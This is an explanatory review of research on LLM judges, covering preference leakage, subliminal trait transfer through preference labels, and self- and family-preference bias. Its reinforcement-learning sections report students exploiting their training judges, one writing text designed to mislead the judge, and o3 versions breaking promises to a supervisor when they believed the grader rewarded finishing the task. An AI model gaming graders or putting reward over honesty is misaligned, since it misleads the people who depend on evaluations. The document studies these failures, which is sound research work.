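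The team trained students on up to 10,000 preferred sequences with SFT, or up to 30,000 pairs with DPO. They then asked each student for its favourite animal, using many wordings of one five-option multiple-choice question. A control student learned from sequences chosen by their neutral likelihood alone. A "swapped" student learned from the main student's pairs with the labels reversed, so it should move away from the animal if the labels carry the preference. The table shows how far each student's preference for the animal shifted relative to the control, and the gap between the main and swapped students after one and two rounds.

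| Animal | Training | Main student | Swapped student | Gap, round 1 | Gap, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | SFT | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| Cat | DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | SFT | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 | 3.72 |
| Lion | DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | SFT | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| Panda | DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The swapped students provide the most convincing evidence. In the first round, reversing the labels reversed the direction of the shift in all six cases, which is hard to explain unless the labels carried the preference.

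DPO had a much larger effect than SFT for cats and lions, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. In their experiment, SFT trained the student on the annotator's own writing. Here the student wrote the sequences for both methods, so SFT didn't have that advantage. This suggests that DPO offers no special protection, and that Li and colleagues' low score had more to do with who wrote the answers and how similar the labels were. The comparison is imperfect because DPO used up to three times as many examples as SFT.

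Transfer was weak for pandas, which the main DPO student favoured more than the swapped student did on only 52% of the questions. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that transfer is stronger for animals the annotator favoured before receiving any instructions. They picked all three animals because the annotator showed some initial preference for them, so transfer might be weaker for a randomly chosen animal.

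They also trained students on numbers written by a biased model, which shifted the students' preference by 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas. They report a larger effect from labels for cats and lions, but they measure the effect of labels as the full gap between the main and swapped students, and the effect of written numbers as a shift in one direction. When both effects are measured against the control, DPO labels had a slightly smaller effect than written numbers for cats (5.47), a much larger one for lions (9.51) and almost none for pandas (0.29).

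### How ordinary labelling differs

The number experiment shows how much labels can pass on under favourable conditions. Subtracting the neutral likelihood removes most of what makes one sequence better or more natural than another, so the bias decides nearly every label, whereas quality decides most labels in ordinary labelling. Choosing the best and worst of five sequences means choosing among 20 ordered pairs, which is about 4.3 bits per example rather than the one bit Magistrali and colleagues describe. Their annotator and student were also the same model, whereas GPT-4 labelled the data for Zephyr, whose student was a Mistral model.

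In a test closer to normal practice, the team showed the annotator two sequences, asked which better reflected its "inner preferences", and averaged its choices over both orders. When a system prompt supplied the bias, the main student favoured the animal more than the swapped student did on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Successful transfer would have put these figures well above 50%. The 0% for cats is a consistent difference in the wrong direction, so the labels evidently changed the students without passing on the intended preference. The paper instead treats these results as a failure to separate the students. Using an annotator fine-tuned to love the animal raised the figures to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats.

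Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) used a related method on real preference data in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They left the existing labels unchanged and chose which pairs to keep. They calculated the same difference in log-likelihood for both answers in a pair, subtracted the rejected answer's value from the preferred answer's, and kept the pairs with the highest results. Using a system prompt that asked for Spanish, they found a subset that contained no Spanish but still taught a student to reply in Spanish.

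Their explanation is that a model's log-probabilities behave approximately like the product of two vectors, one for the prompt *p* and response *r*, and one for the system prompt *s*:

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p, r), \phi(s) \rangle$$

Nearly every answer then has a slight positive or negative correlation with any given trait. One correlation is too weak to notice, but thousands in the same direction add up. The effect also appeared in students from other model families, so it does not require the annotator and student to be copies of the same model.

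*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the method to select 25,000 pairs from a set of 740,000. Students trained on the selected pairs with DPO became more sycophantic, or more misaligned, than students trained on a random subset. Real projects don't select data with a hidden system prompt, but many use an annotator's scores to decide which pairs to keep. If those scores lean slightly but consistently towards one style, the selection could add to whatever the labels pass on.

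### When a judge scores the student throughout training

An annotator labels a fixed set of pairs once, but in reinforcement learning a judge can score new answers at every step, so the student can learn what that judge rewards. Three studies from 2026 trained students against one judge and also scored them with other judges.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on medical questions. During training, GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded Qwen3 on a separate medical benchmark. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

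A fixed bias can't produce this pattern. If GPT-4o-mini always scored answers 20 points too high, its curve would be higher, but the two curves would still rise and fall together. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the student was learning to exploit its training judge. They acknowledge that Claude's errors could have changed as the answers changed, although the kinds of criteria that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited also pointed to exploitation.

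GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and unrelated to it, so the gap could have more to do with accuracy than with family. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B against either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied at each checkpoint. The table shows the share that all three rejected.

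| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both training judges came from the same developer, so accuracy probably explains most of the difference between them. However, this measure would not detect a preference shared by OpenAI's models, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three judges reject it. Any mistake that GPT-5.4 also makes is therefore not counted.

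Mahmoud and colleagues also found that, even after training against a stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained student, while judges without it preferred the original model. The student's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Changing the judge would not solve this problem, because judges from different families can miss the same faults if they all use the same criteria.

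Of the three studies, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to preference leakage. GPT-OSS-120B labelled answers with scores, and the team trained Qwen3 models on these labels to serve as judges. Those judges then scored Llama 3.1 8B during its training. GPT-OSS-120B wrote none of the answers, so its preferences could reach the Llama student only through the Qwen judges' scores.

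Some of the Qwen judges gave scores without reasoning. Students trained against them eventually received nearly perfect scores from them, but lower and lower scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Other Qwen judges had also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. Students trained against these judges improved their scores from both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard v2.0. On the creative writing questions, the Llama student scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

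In all 100 answers the team inspected, the student had avoided the task and written text designed to mislead the judge. Without this inspection, the high score would have looked like a great success. It reflected a weakness in the judges, which the student had found through scores alone. A second judge did not expose the problem, but both judges, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, are from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether a Claude or Gemini judge would have been misled too.

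A training judge's agreement with another judge on existing answers does little to predict how highly that other judge will rate the resulting students. Two versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge, one trained with GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and one without, agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well (85.9 and 85.1 out of 100). Only the version trained with the reasoning led to students that GPT-OSS-120B rated highly.

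### Learning to side with the grader

In these experiments, students learned by trial and error what a particular judge rewards. A more capable model may also act on its beliefs about what a grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

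They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finishing the task. Both copies then faced coding tasks they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

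The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. In separate coding tests, beliefs about the grader also tended to become more influential, while the influence of beliefs about users and developers changed little. The late version was therefore not just more suggestible generally.

A model like this could weaken the protection that a separate judge offers. If it can guess which judge a benchmark uses, it might adapt its answers to that judge without having trained on the judge's labels. This is an extrapolation, since Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs about an imagined grader and did not measure benchmark scores under two real graders.

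### What a reward model inherits

Some projects put a reward model between the annotator and the student. Developers usually build the reward model from an ordinary language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's preferences.

Researchers gave ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every possible one-token reply. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

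To check that the preference data wasn't responsible, the team trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on the same pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, more than UltraFeedback contains. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

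A student can therefore acquire a model family's preferences even if people wrote every label. For example, a student trained with a Llama-based reward model might score slightly higher with a Llama judge. Nobody seems to have tested this, and preferences for single words are only weak evidence of an effect on win rates, but the possibility is a good reason to include the reward model's base model in a record of lineage.

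### Do repeated rounds strengthen the effect?

Many projects label data, train the student, then collect and label the student's new answers. In the second such round in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, the gap between the main and swapped students grew for all three animals with SFT but shrank for all three with DPO. These results only partly support the abstract's claim that hidden preferences strengthen over repeated rounds.

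Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested more rounds in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism about luck, and repeatedly trained them on their own output. With SFT, the trait usually faded or stayed level. For DPO, they always labelled the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected. The trait then reliably grew if each round continued from the previous round's model, but mostly did not if each round restarted from the original model.

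This may explain why a second round of DPO weakened the preference for animals. In that study, both answers in each pair came from the current student, so they did not become more different as the trait spread. Roe and colleagues compared each new model with the original, so the contrast grew every time. They also always preferred the newer model's answer, which is an extreme case because a real annotator would not do so every time.

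There is older evidence that repeated rounds help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for a student's score from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for people's true preferences, after training in *k* rounds:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Here *d* measures how far the student has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Splitting the same amount of movement into *k* rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels each time, adds βd log *k* to the score. Going from one round to three adds about 1.1βd, but a fourth adds only about 0.3βd. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also found that the gains began to level off after three rounds, and that restarting each round from the original model was most robust.

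Both analyses assume that the fresh labels reflect the true standard. Fresh labels can correct the reward model's mistakes about what the annotator prefers, but not the annotator's bias. If GPT-4 favors the style of its own model family, each new set of GPT-4 labels will repeat that bias. More rounds would bring the student closer to GPT-4's preferences, and a judge related to GPT-4 would score that as progress.

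The 5.2% score is therefore fairly reassuring for a project that labels a fixed set of pairs once and trains on them once, as long as neither the annotator nor a closely related model wrote the answers. Zephyr only partly meets that condition, because GPT-4 wrote some of the answers in UltraFeedback as well as labelling them. The score is much less reassuring for projects that relabel a student's answers over many rounds while continuing to train the same model, and offers almost no reassurance for those that keep a judge in the training loop.

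## How can family bias be told apart from a real difference in quality?

A judge that prefers models from its own family may be right, as GPT-4.1 could have been when it placed seven OpenAI models at the top of Arena-Hard. Measuring bias requires an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Researchers have used other judges, human raters and tasks whose answers a program can check. With any of these methods, they can mistake something else for bias, most often a judge's inability to tell which answer is better.

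### Comparing judges instead of candidates

*Who Judges Matters*, a study from September 2026, relies mainly on other judges to tell bias from quality. It covers four families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 prompts, making six pairs per prompt. One judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. A win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. A pair also counts as a tie if the judge's verdict changes when the order is swapped. A family's "support" is its average score over all its comparisons.

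The table shows each family's support from its own judge and from the other three, along with two measures of the judge's bias in percentage points.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's support for the other families | Support from the other judges | Gap within one judge | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
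| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

The gap between a judge's scores for its own family and its scores for other families can reflect both bias and a real difference in quality. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 16 points more than it gave the other families, while Yi's judge scored Yi like the others, so Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers the best and Yi's the worst, so an unbiased judge would also have favoured Qwen and would have scored Yi below the others.

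The algebra shows how quality gets in. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the support that judge *j* gives to candidate family *c*, and write it as

$$P(j,c) = \tfrac{1}{2} + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here *b_c* is how much better than average the panel finds family *c*, and γ*_jc* is how far judge *j* departs from the panel's view of that family. The *b* terms sum to zero across families, and the γ terms sum to zero across both judges and families. No term for a generous or strict judge is needed, because every comparison shares out exactly one point. For family *f*, the gap within its own judge is

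$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \frac{4}{3}\left(b_f + \gamma_{ff}\right)$$

The factor of 4/3 appears because the other three families' terms must average −1/3 of the family's own. Quality, *b_f*, is still part of the result. Keeping the candidate fixed and changing the judge gives

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

All the judges are now rating the same answers, so *b_f* cancels. Qwen's bias estimate falls from 0.160 to 0.076, and Yi's rises from −0.004 to 0.076. The gap within one judge had overstated Qwen's bias by 8.4 points because Qwen's answers were better, and understated Yi's by 8.0 points because Yi's were weaker. Across the four families, that gap correlated with ability at 0.95, so it mostly measured the quality of each family's answers.

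In all four families, the family's own judge favours its model more than the other judges do, by an average of 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). This gap overstates the bias of any single judge. When Gemma's judge favours Gemma over Yi, it lowers Yi's support from other judges, which makes Yi's own judge look more biased. If every judge is biased only towards its own family's model, and by the same amount, that bias is three quarters of the gap, or about 5 points. If the biases were allowed to differ, the estimate for Llama's judge would be only about 1 point. The preference leakage score has a similar problem because it adds two judges' biases together.

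The team says that no judge scored its own answers. However, a larger and a smaller model from each family judged the same answers, so the claim can hold for both runs only if some other model wrote those answers. The average gap was 6.7 points with the larger judges and between 4.6 and 6.6 with the smaller ones. If judges had been favoring their own answers, the two runs would probably have differed more, so self-preference is unlikely to explain the result.

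### Human labels, familiar text and answer order

Using the panel's average as the measure of quality assumes that the judges don't share mistaken preferences. To check this, the team had three researchers label 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them, and dropped one labeller whose work failed criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs. On the 248 of these that could be matched to verdicts from all four judges, the odds that a judge supported an answer were about 45% higher when the answer came from the judge's own family. Adding the human label to the regression left that figure almost unchanged, at 47%.

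This makes shared taste a less likely explanation, but human labels are a noisy measure of quality. The two labellers agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so controlling for their labels removes only part of the effect of quality. The judges were also weak, matching the human labels 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always giving the most common label.

The team also measured how predictable each judge found the answers. On average, a judge gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave to a token from another family. Adding predictability to the regression cut the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116, a fall of 61%. The remaining 39% is not a cleaner estimate of bias, because controlling for predictability removes part of the bias itself if judges favour related models for their familiar text, and removes some real quality if clear writing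 is also more predictable.

Answer order had a much larger effect than family. Swapping the two answers reversed the verdict on 55.4% of pairs. Occasional slips can't explain that rate, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time contradicts itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 50%. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q*, it contradicts itself with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which can approach 100%. Gemma's judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, which fits a *q* of about 0.88.

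Judging each pair in both orders cancels this habit, but it also counts a pair as a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order, which dilutes any family preference. The average gap was 21.1 points on the pairs where judges were consistent. That subset is unusual because the steadier judges count for more in it, so the 21.1 shouldn't replace the 6.7.

A panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different outcome from the balanced four-family panel on 18.5% of pairs. Not all of that difference is due to family preference. A panel of Gemma alone differed on 58.3% of pairs, mostly because it favored the first answer, and the study gives no comparable figure for an equally small panel of unrelated judges. The 18.5% is therefore better read as the effect of changing the panel than as the effect of family bias.

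### When the judge is simply guessing

Several studies have tried to measure self-preference against an outside standard of quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions with checkable answers. The paper looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. In mathematics, when Qwen 2.5 72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is usually the correct one of the two.

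Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as a "gold" standard. It defines self-preference as the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the gold judges give it. By this measure, some judges that appear to favour themselves do not. Qwen 2.5 72B gave itself a 52.3% win rate against Llama 3.1 70B, higher than the 50.0% Llama gave it, but the gold judges gave it 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated itself.

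The gold judges agreed with human raters on 74 of 100 pairs and gave the stronger model a similar win rate (66% against 63%). Chen, Wang and colleagues chose gold judges from other families to avoid preference leakage, but one of the models they tested, Gemma 2 9B, comes from Google, as does the gold judge Gemini. If the two share preferences, Gemma would look less biased than it is.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that an outside standard isn't enough. A model tends to judge badly on the same questions it answers badly, and bad judging can look like self-preference. Let *A* be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is better than its rival's. Let *E* be the probability that it votes for itself on those questions, which is earned preference, and *U* the probability that it does so on the rest, which is unearned.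 The win rate it gives itself then exceeds the true one by

$$\text{Bias} = (1 - A)\,U - A\,(1 - E)$$

If a judge's answers are better on 30% of questions and it votes by tossing a coin, *E* and *U* are both 50%, so the bias is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 20 points. The judge appears to favour itself heavily, although it has no preference.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore look only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse, and compare the judge's behaviour with a control. They find another model whose answer to the same question was also worse than the rival's, and have the judge compare that "proxy" answer with the rival's. If *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer listed, the excess on question *x* is

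$$\Delta s(x) = s(x, o_{\text{judge}}, o_{\text{rival}}) - s(x, o_{\text{proxy}}, o_{\text{rival}})$$

where each *o* is that model's answer. A judge that is merely guessing will do so in both comparisons, so the difference will be about zero. A judge that favours its own writing will vote more often for its own poor answer than for someone else's.

The control removes much of the measured self-preference, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives conflicting accounts of how much. The abstract states that 51% of earlier findings remain significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the effect survives. The body attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to poor judging, leaving 10.4%. The lay summary on the conference page states that real self-preference is absent from 89.6% of reported instances.

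The results table supports the paper's main text. The effect remains significant in 28 of the table's 54 combinations of judge and dataset (52%), so it can't be absent from 89.6% of them. The average percentage reduction is 89.6% without the four results on news summaries and 93.5% with them.

Even so, the 10.4% figure understates the remaining bias. The reduction is measured from the rate at which a judge votes for its own inferior answer. A judge choosing at random would do so 50% of the time, so much of the starting rate does not reflect bias. In the 28 significant cases, the excess over the control averages 10 percentage points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42.1% of the time, a substantial bias of 23.3 points.

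The control also changes which judges look biased. In comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, Chen, Wang and colleagues measured a bias of 41.7 points for the tiny Qwen 2.5 0.5B and only 2.6 points for the much larger Qwen 2.5 32B. Using the same data, Roytburg and colleagues found that the tiny model was guessing, since it voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' equally often. The 32B model, which had looked nearly fair, favoured its own inferior answers by 11.9 points.

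The two studies also had different results for a common remedy, which is to have the judge reason step by step before its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. With the proxy control, reasoning had no consistent benefit. For Qwen 2.5 7B in mathematics, the excess was 9.4 points without reasoning and 18.9 with it, but the figure without reasoning comes from only 29 questions, so the increase may be noise.

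### Does guessing explain family preference and leakage too?

Roytburg and colleagues did not measure family preference, but they did repeat their analysis without proxies from the judge's own family. The average excess changed by only about 0.3 percentage points. If judges strongly favoured poor answers from their own family, excluding those proxies should have made self-preference look noticeably larger. However, it is unclear how many of the proxies came from the judge's family, so the comparison could have missed a moderate family preference.

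Their objection applies to part of *Who Judges Matters*. Comparing judges on the same answers controls for the quality of the answers, but not for how well the judges recognize quality. Guessing pulls a judge's support for every family towards 50%, which raises its support for weak families.

Yi is the clearest case of a gap that random guessing could explain. Its judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others an average of 50.1%, both close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The other judges gave Yi 42.1%, so a Yi judge that always guessed would show a gap of 7.9 points without favoring Yi. The measured gap was 7.6 points. The human labels don't resolve this, because they adjust for the quality of the answers but not for the judge's skill. A better check would be whether Yi's judge can pick the stronger answer when neither comes from Yi.

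Guessing can't explain Gemma's result, because it can pull support up to 50% but not past it. Gemma's own judge gave Gemma 54.3% support, while the other judges gave it 45.9%. Gemma's judge also reversed itself on 79% of pairs. Those count as ties, which pull its support for Gemma toward 50%. If the 79% rate held for pairs with a Gemma answer, about 70% of the judge's consistent verdicts favored Gemma.

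The results for Qwen and Llama are harder to interpret because the panel rated both above average, and a more discerning judge would rate a strong family higher than the other judges do. Qwen's judge was the most consistent of the four, so some of its 7.6 points may reflect better judgment. The evidence for family preference is therefore strong for one family and ambiguous for the other three.

The largest preference leakage results are stronger evidence of bias. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's student had a win rate of 55.1% when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini judged. These rates fall on opposite sides of 50%, so guessing can't account for the disagreement. At least one judge must have been biased, or the two must have applied different criteria. Smaller gaps on the same side of 50% are weaker evidence, because an accurate judge and an inaccurate one would also disagree about two students of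 unequal quality.

The objection also matters less for leakage because a student's score is inflated whether the judge favors its style or shares its errors. Suppose GPT-4o has learned something false and so accepts the same error from any model. The proxy control would count this as poor judging, since GPT-4o is as lenient with other models' answers as with its own. But a student trained on GPT-4o's answers is likely to repeat GPT-4o's errors more often than other students do, and a GPT-4o judge will not mark them down.

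A direct test would give a judge equally poor answers from its own student and from an unrelated student, each paired with the same better answer. This would show whether the judge favours its own student's poor answers over other poor answers, and the raw win rates would show how much the student gains in total. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Adjusting for quality with regression

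Regression can estimate self-preference and family preference separately. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models and had three trained people rate each one on qualities such as completeness and correctness. The same nine models then rated all the answers. The score that judge *j* gives to model *m* is modelled as

$$\tilde{S} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[m = j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[m \text{ is a relative of } j] + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

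*S* is the average human rating, δ*_j* is the judge's general leniency, β*_j* is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and η*_d* allows for differences between the rated qualities. The bracketed terms equal 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise, so γ*_j* measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. The β*_j* term handles much of the problem of guessing, because a judge that can't recognize quality will have a β near zero.

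Judges from the GPT and Claude families gave models from their own family higher scores than the human ratings warranted, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preferences of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small but about equal to the gap between the two models' scores. The results were similar when judges from unrelated families replaced the human raters as the standard.

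The regression has no term for the model that wrote the answer, so it still compares candidates within each judge. If human ratings miss some of what makes GPT-4o's answers good, the regression will count that missing quality as GPT-4o's self-preference. This is a real possibility because the raters' agreement was low by one standard measure (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect), although all three gave the same rating on 81% of items. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the ratings could inflate their estimates.

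*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, uses a regression on 7,489 verdicts to control for each judge's strictness and each tested model's average failure rate. With these controls, judges were still modestly less likely to call answers from models in their own family unacceptable. The ranking of the models stayed the same after the adjustment, so a family preference can be real without changing a ranking.

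Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 questions, and the team treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. The team then measured how often a judge chose its own answer over an equal one in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often the judge chose a designated answer when comparing two other models.

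Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed almost no bias either way. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Capable judges were generally no fairer than weak ones.

This method has the same flaw as the gap within one judge. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by more than 0.25 points on over half of the answers, so many "equal" pairs were probably unequal. Yang, Hu and colleagues say that their baseline removes general preferences for style or length, but it can't correct for one model's answers being more appealing. If all judges tend to prefer LongCat's answers, LongCat will seem to favour itself. Having the other 19 judges compare the same pairs would show whether they do.

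### Do clear criteria help?

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether bias disappears when a judge only has to check whether an answer meets a stated criterion. They used 12 judges on programming problems and on instructions that a program can verify, such as avoiding commas. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

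On the programming problems, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 and GPT-OSS-120B had a ratio of 6. The bias is smaller than these ratios suggest. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, and a judge that almost never passes other models' failures will have a large ratio even if it passes only a modest share of its own. On the verifiable instructions, most judges had ratios between 1 and 1.5, and few were clearly above 1.

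Strong models' errors might also be harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly, and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups where its code was hardest to judge. For GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio in the hardest group was 1.1, which is no evidence of self-preference, though it was higher in the easier groups. Shared mistakes remain a possible explanation for GPT-5's ratio, since a model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it again when checking that code.

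Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, and took the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. Compared with how each judge rated other models, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Google's small Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9. The two larger Gemma judges overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3.1 and 4.4 points, which the team saw as signs of family preference.

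Comparing judges on the same candidate weakens that last claim. Both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3.2 to 4.9 points. Many of the same judges underrated GPT-5, in one case by 12.5 points. Judges that have trouble telling strong answers from weak ones would be expected to produce this pattern even without family bias. GPT-5's favourable rating of itself is harder to dismiss, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, another capable judge, overrated GPT-5 by only 1.9 points.

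## Why does a judge prefer text from related models?

A judge on Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval compares two unlabelled answers, so if it favours a related model's answer, the cause must be in the text. Researchers have proposed four causes. The judge may recognize which model wrote the answer, prefer its style and format, find it more predictable, or share the writer's mistakes. These causes overlap, but which remedies will work depends on which causes are responsible, and a few experiments can help distinguish them.

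### Recognizing the author

The idea that judges favour writing they recognize as their own comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B pairs of news summaries, one by the judge and one by a person or another model. They asked the judge to pick the better summary in one task and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 was best at recognizing its own summaries. All three judges most easily told their own summaries apart from those written by people, and their self-preference was also strongest in those comparisons.

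The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognized their own summaries. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This trend persisted when the team fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels, so it is unlikely to be a side effect of one kind of training.

Telling a judge who wrote something affects its scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model picked 20 story elements from a prewritten list of 200, so the judges never saw any model's own prose. The judges rated the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, self-preference was 0.003 points after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. That figure excludes two judges that gave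 nearly everything the same few scores; including them raises it to 0.18. Describing a selection as the judge's own, rather than another model's, raised its average score by 0.43 points, regardless of which model made it.

The evidence on unlabelled text is more mixed. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer reading-comprehension questions and give reasons, then judge pairs in which only one answer was correct. Replacing two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize it and less likely to choose it when it was wrong. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the effect can't be explained only by the edits making the answers worse. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for guessing to this test, two of the smaller judges favoured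 their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 and 7.6 percentage points. Only Llama 4 Scout still showed a self-preference, of 6.5 points.

Pombal and colleagues also asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. On programming problems, when judges identified their own failed code as theirs, they wrongly passed it 1.88 times as often as failed code from unrelated models. When they didn't identify it as theirs, the ratio was 0.72. Recognizing their own code may make judges more lenient, but they may also be more inclined to claim code they already believe is correct.

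If recognition explains preference leakage, the judge would have to recognize answers from its student, a model trained on its data. Li and colleagues tested this by asking each judge whether a given answer came from its student, and which of two answers did.

| Judge | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with two answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.2% | 44.2% |
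| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8% | 29.8% |

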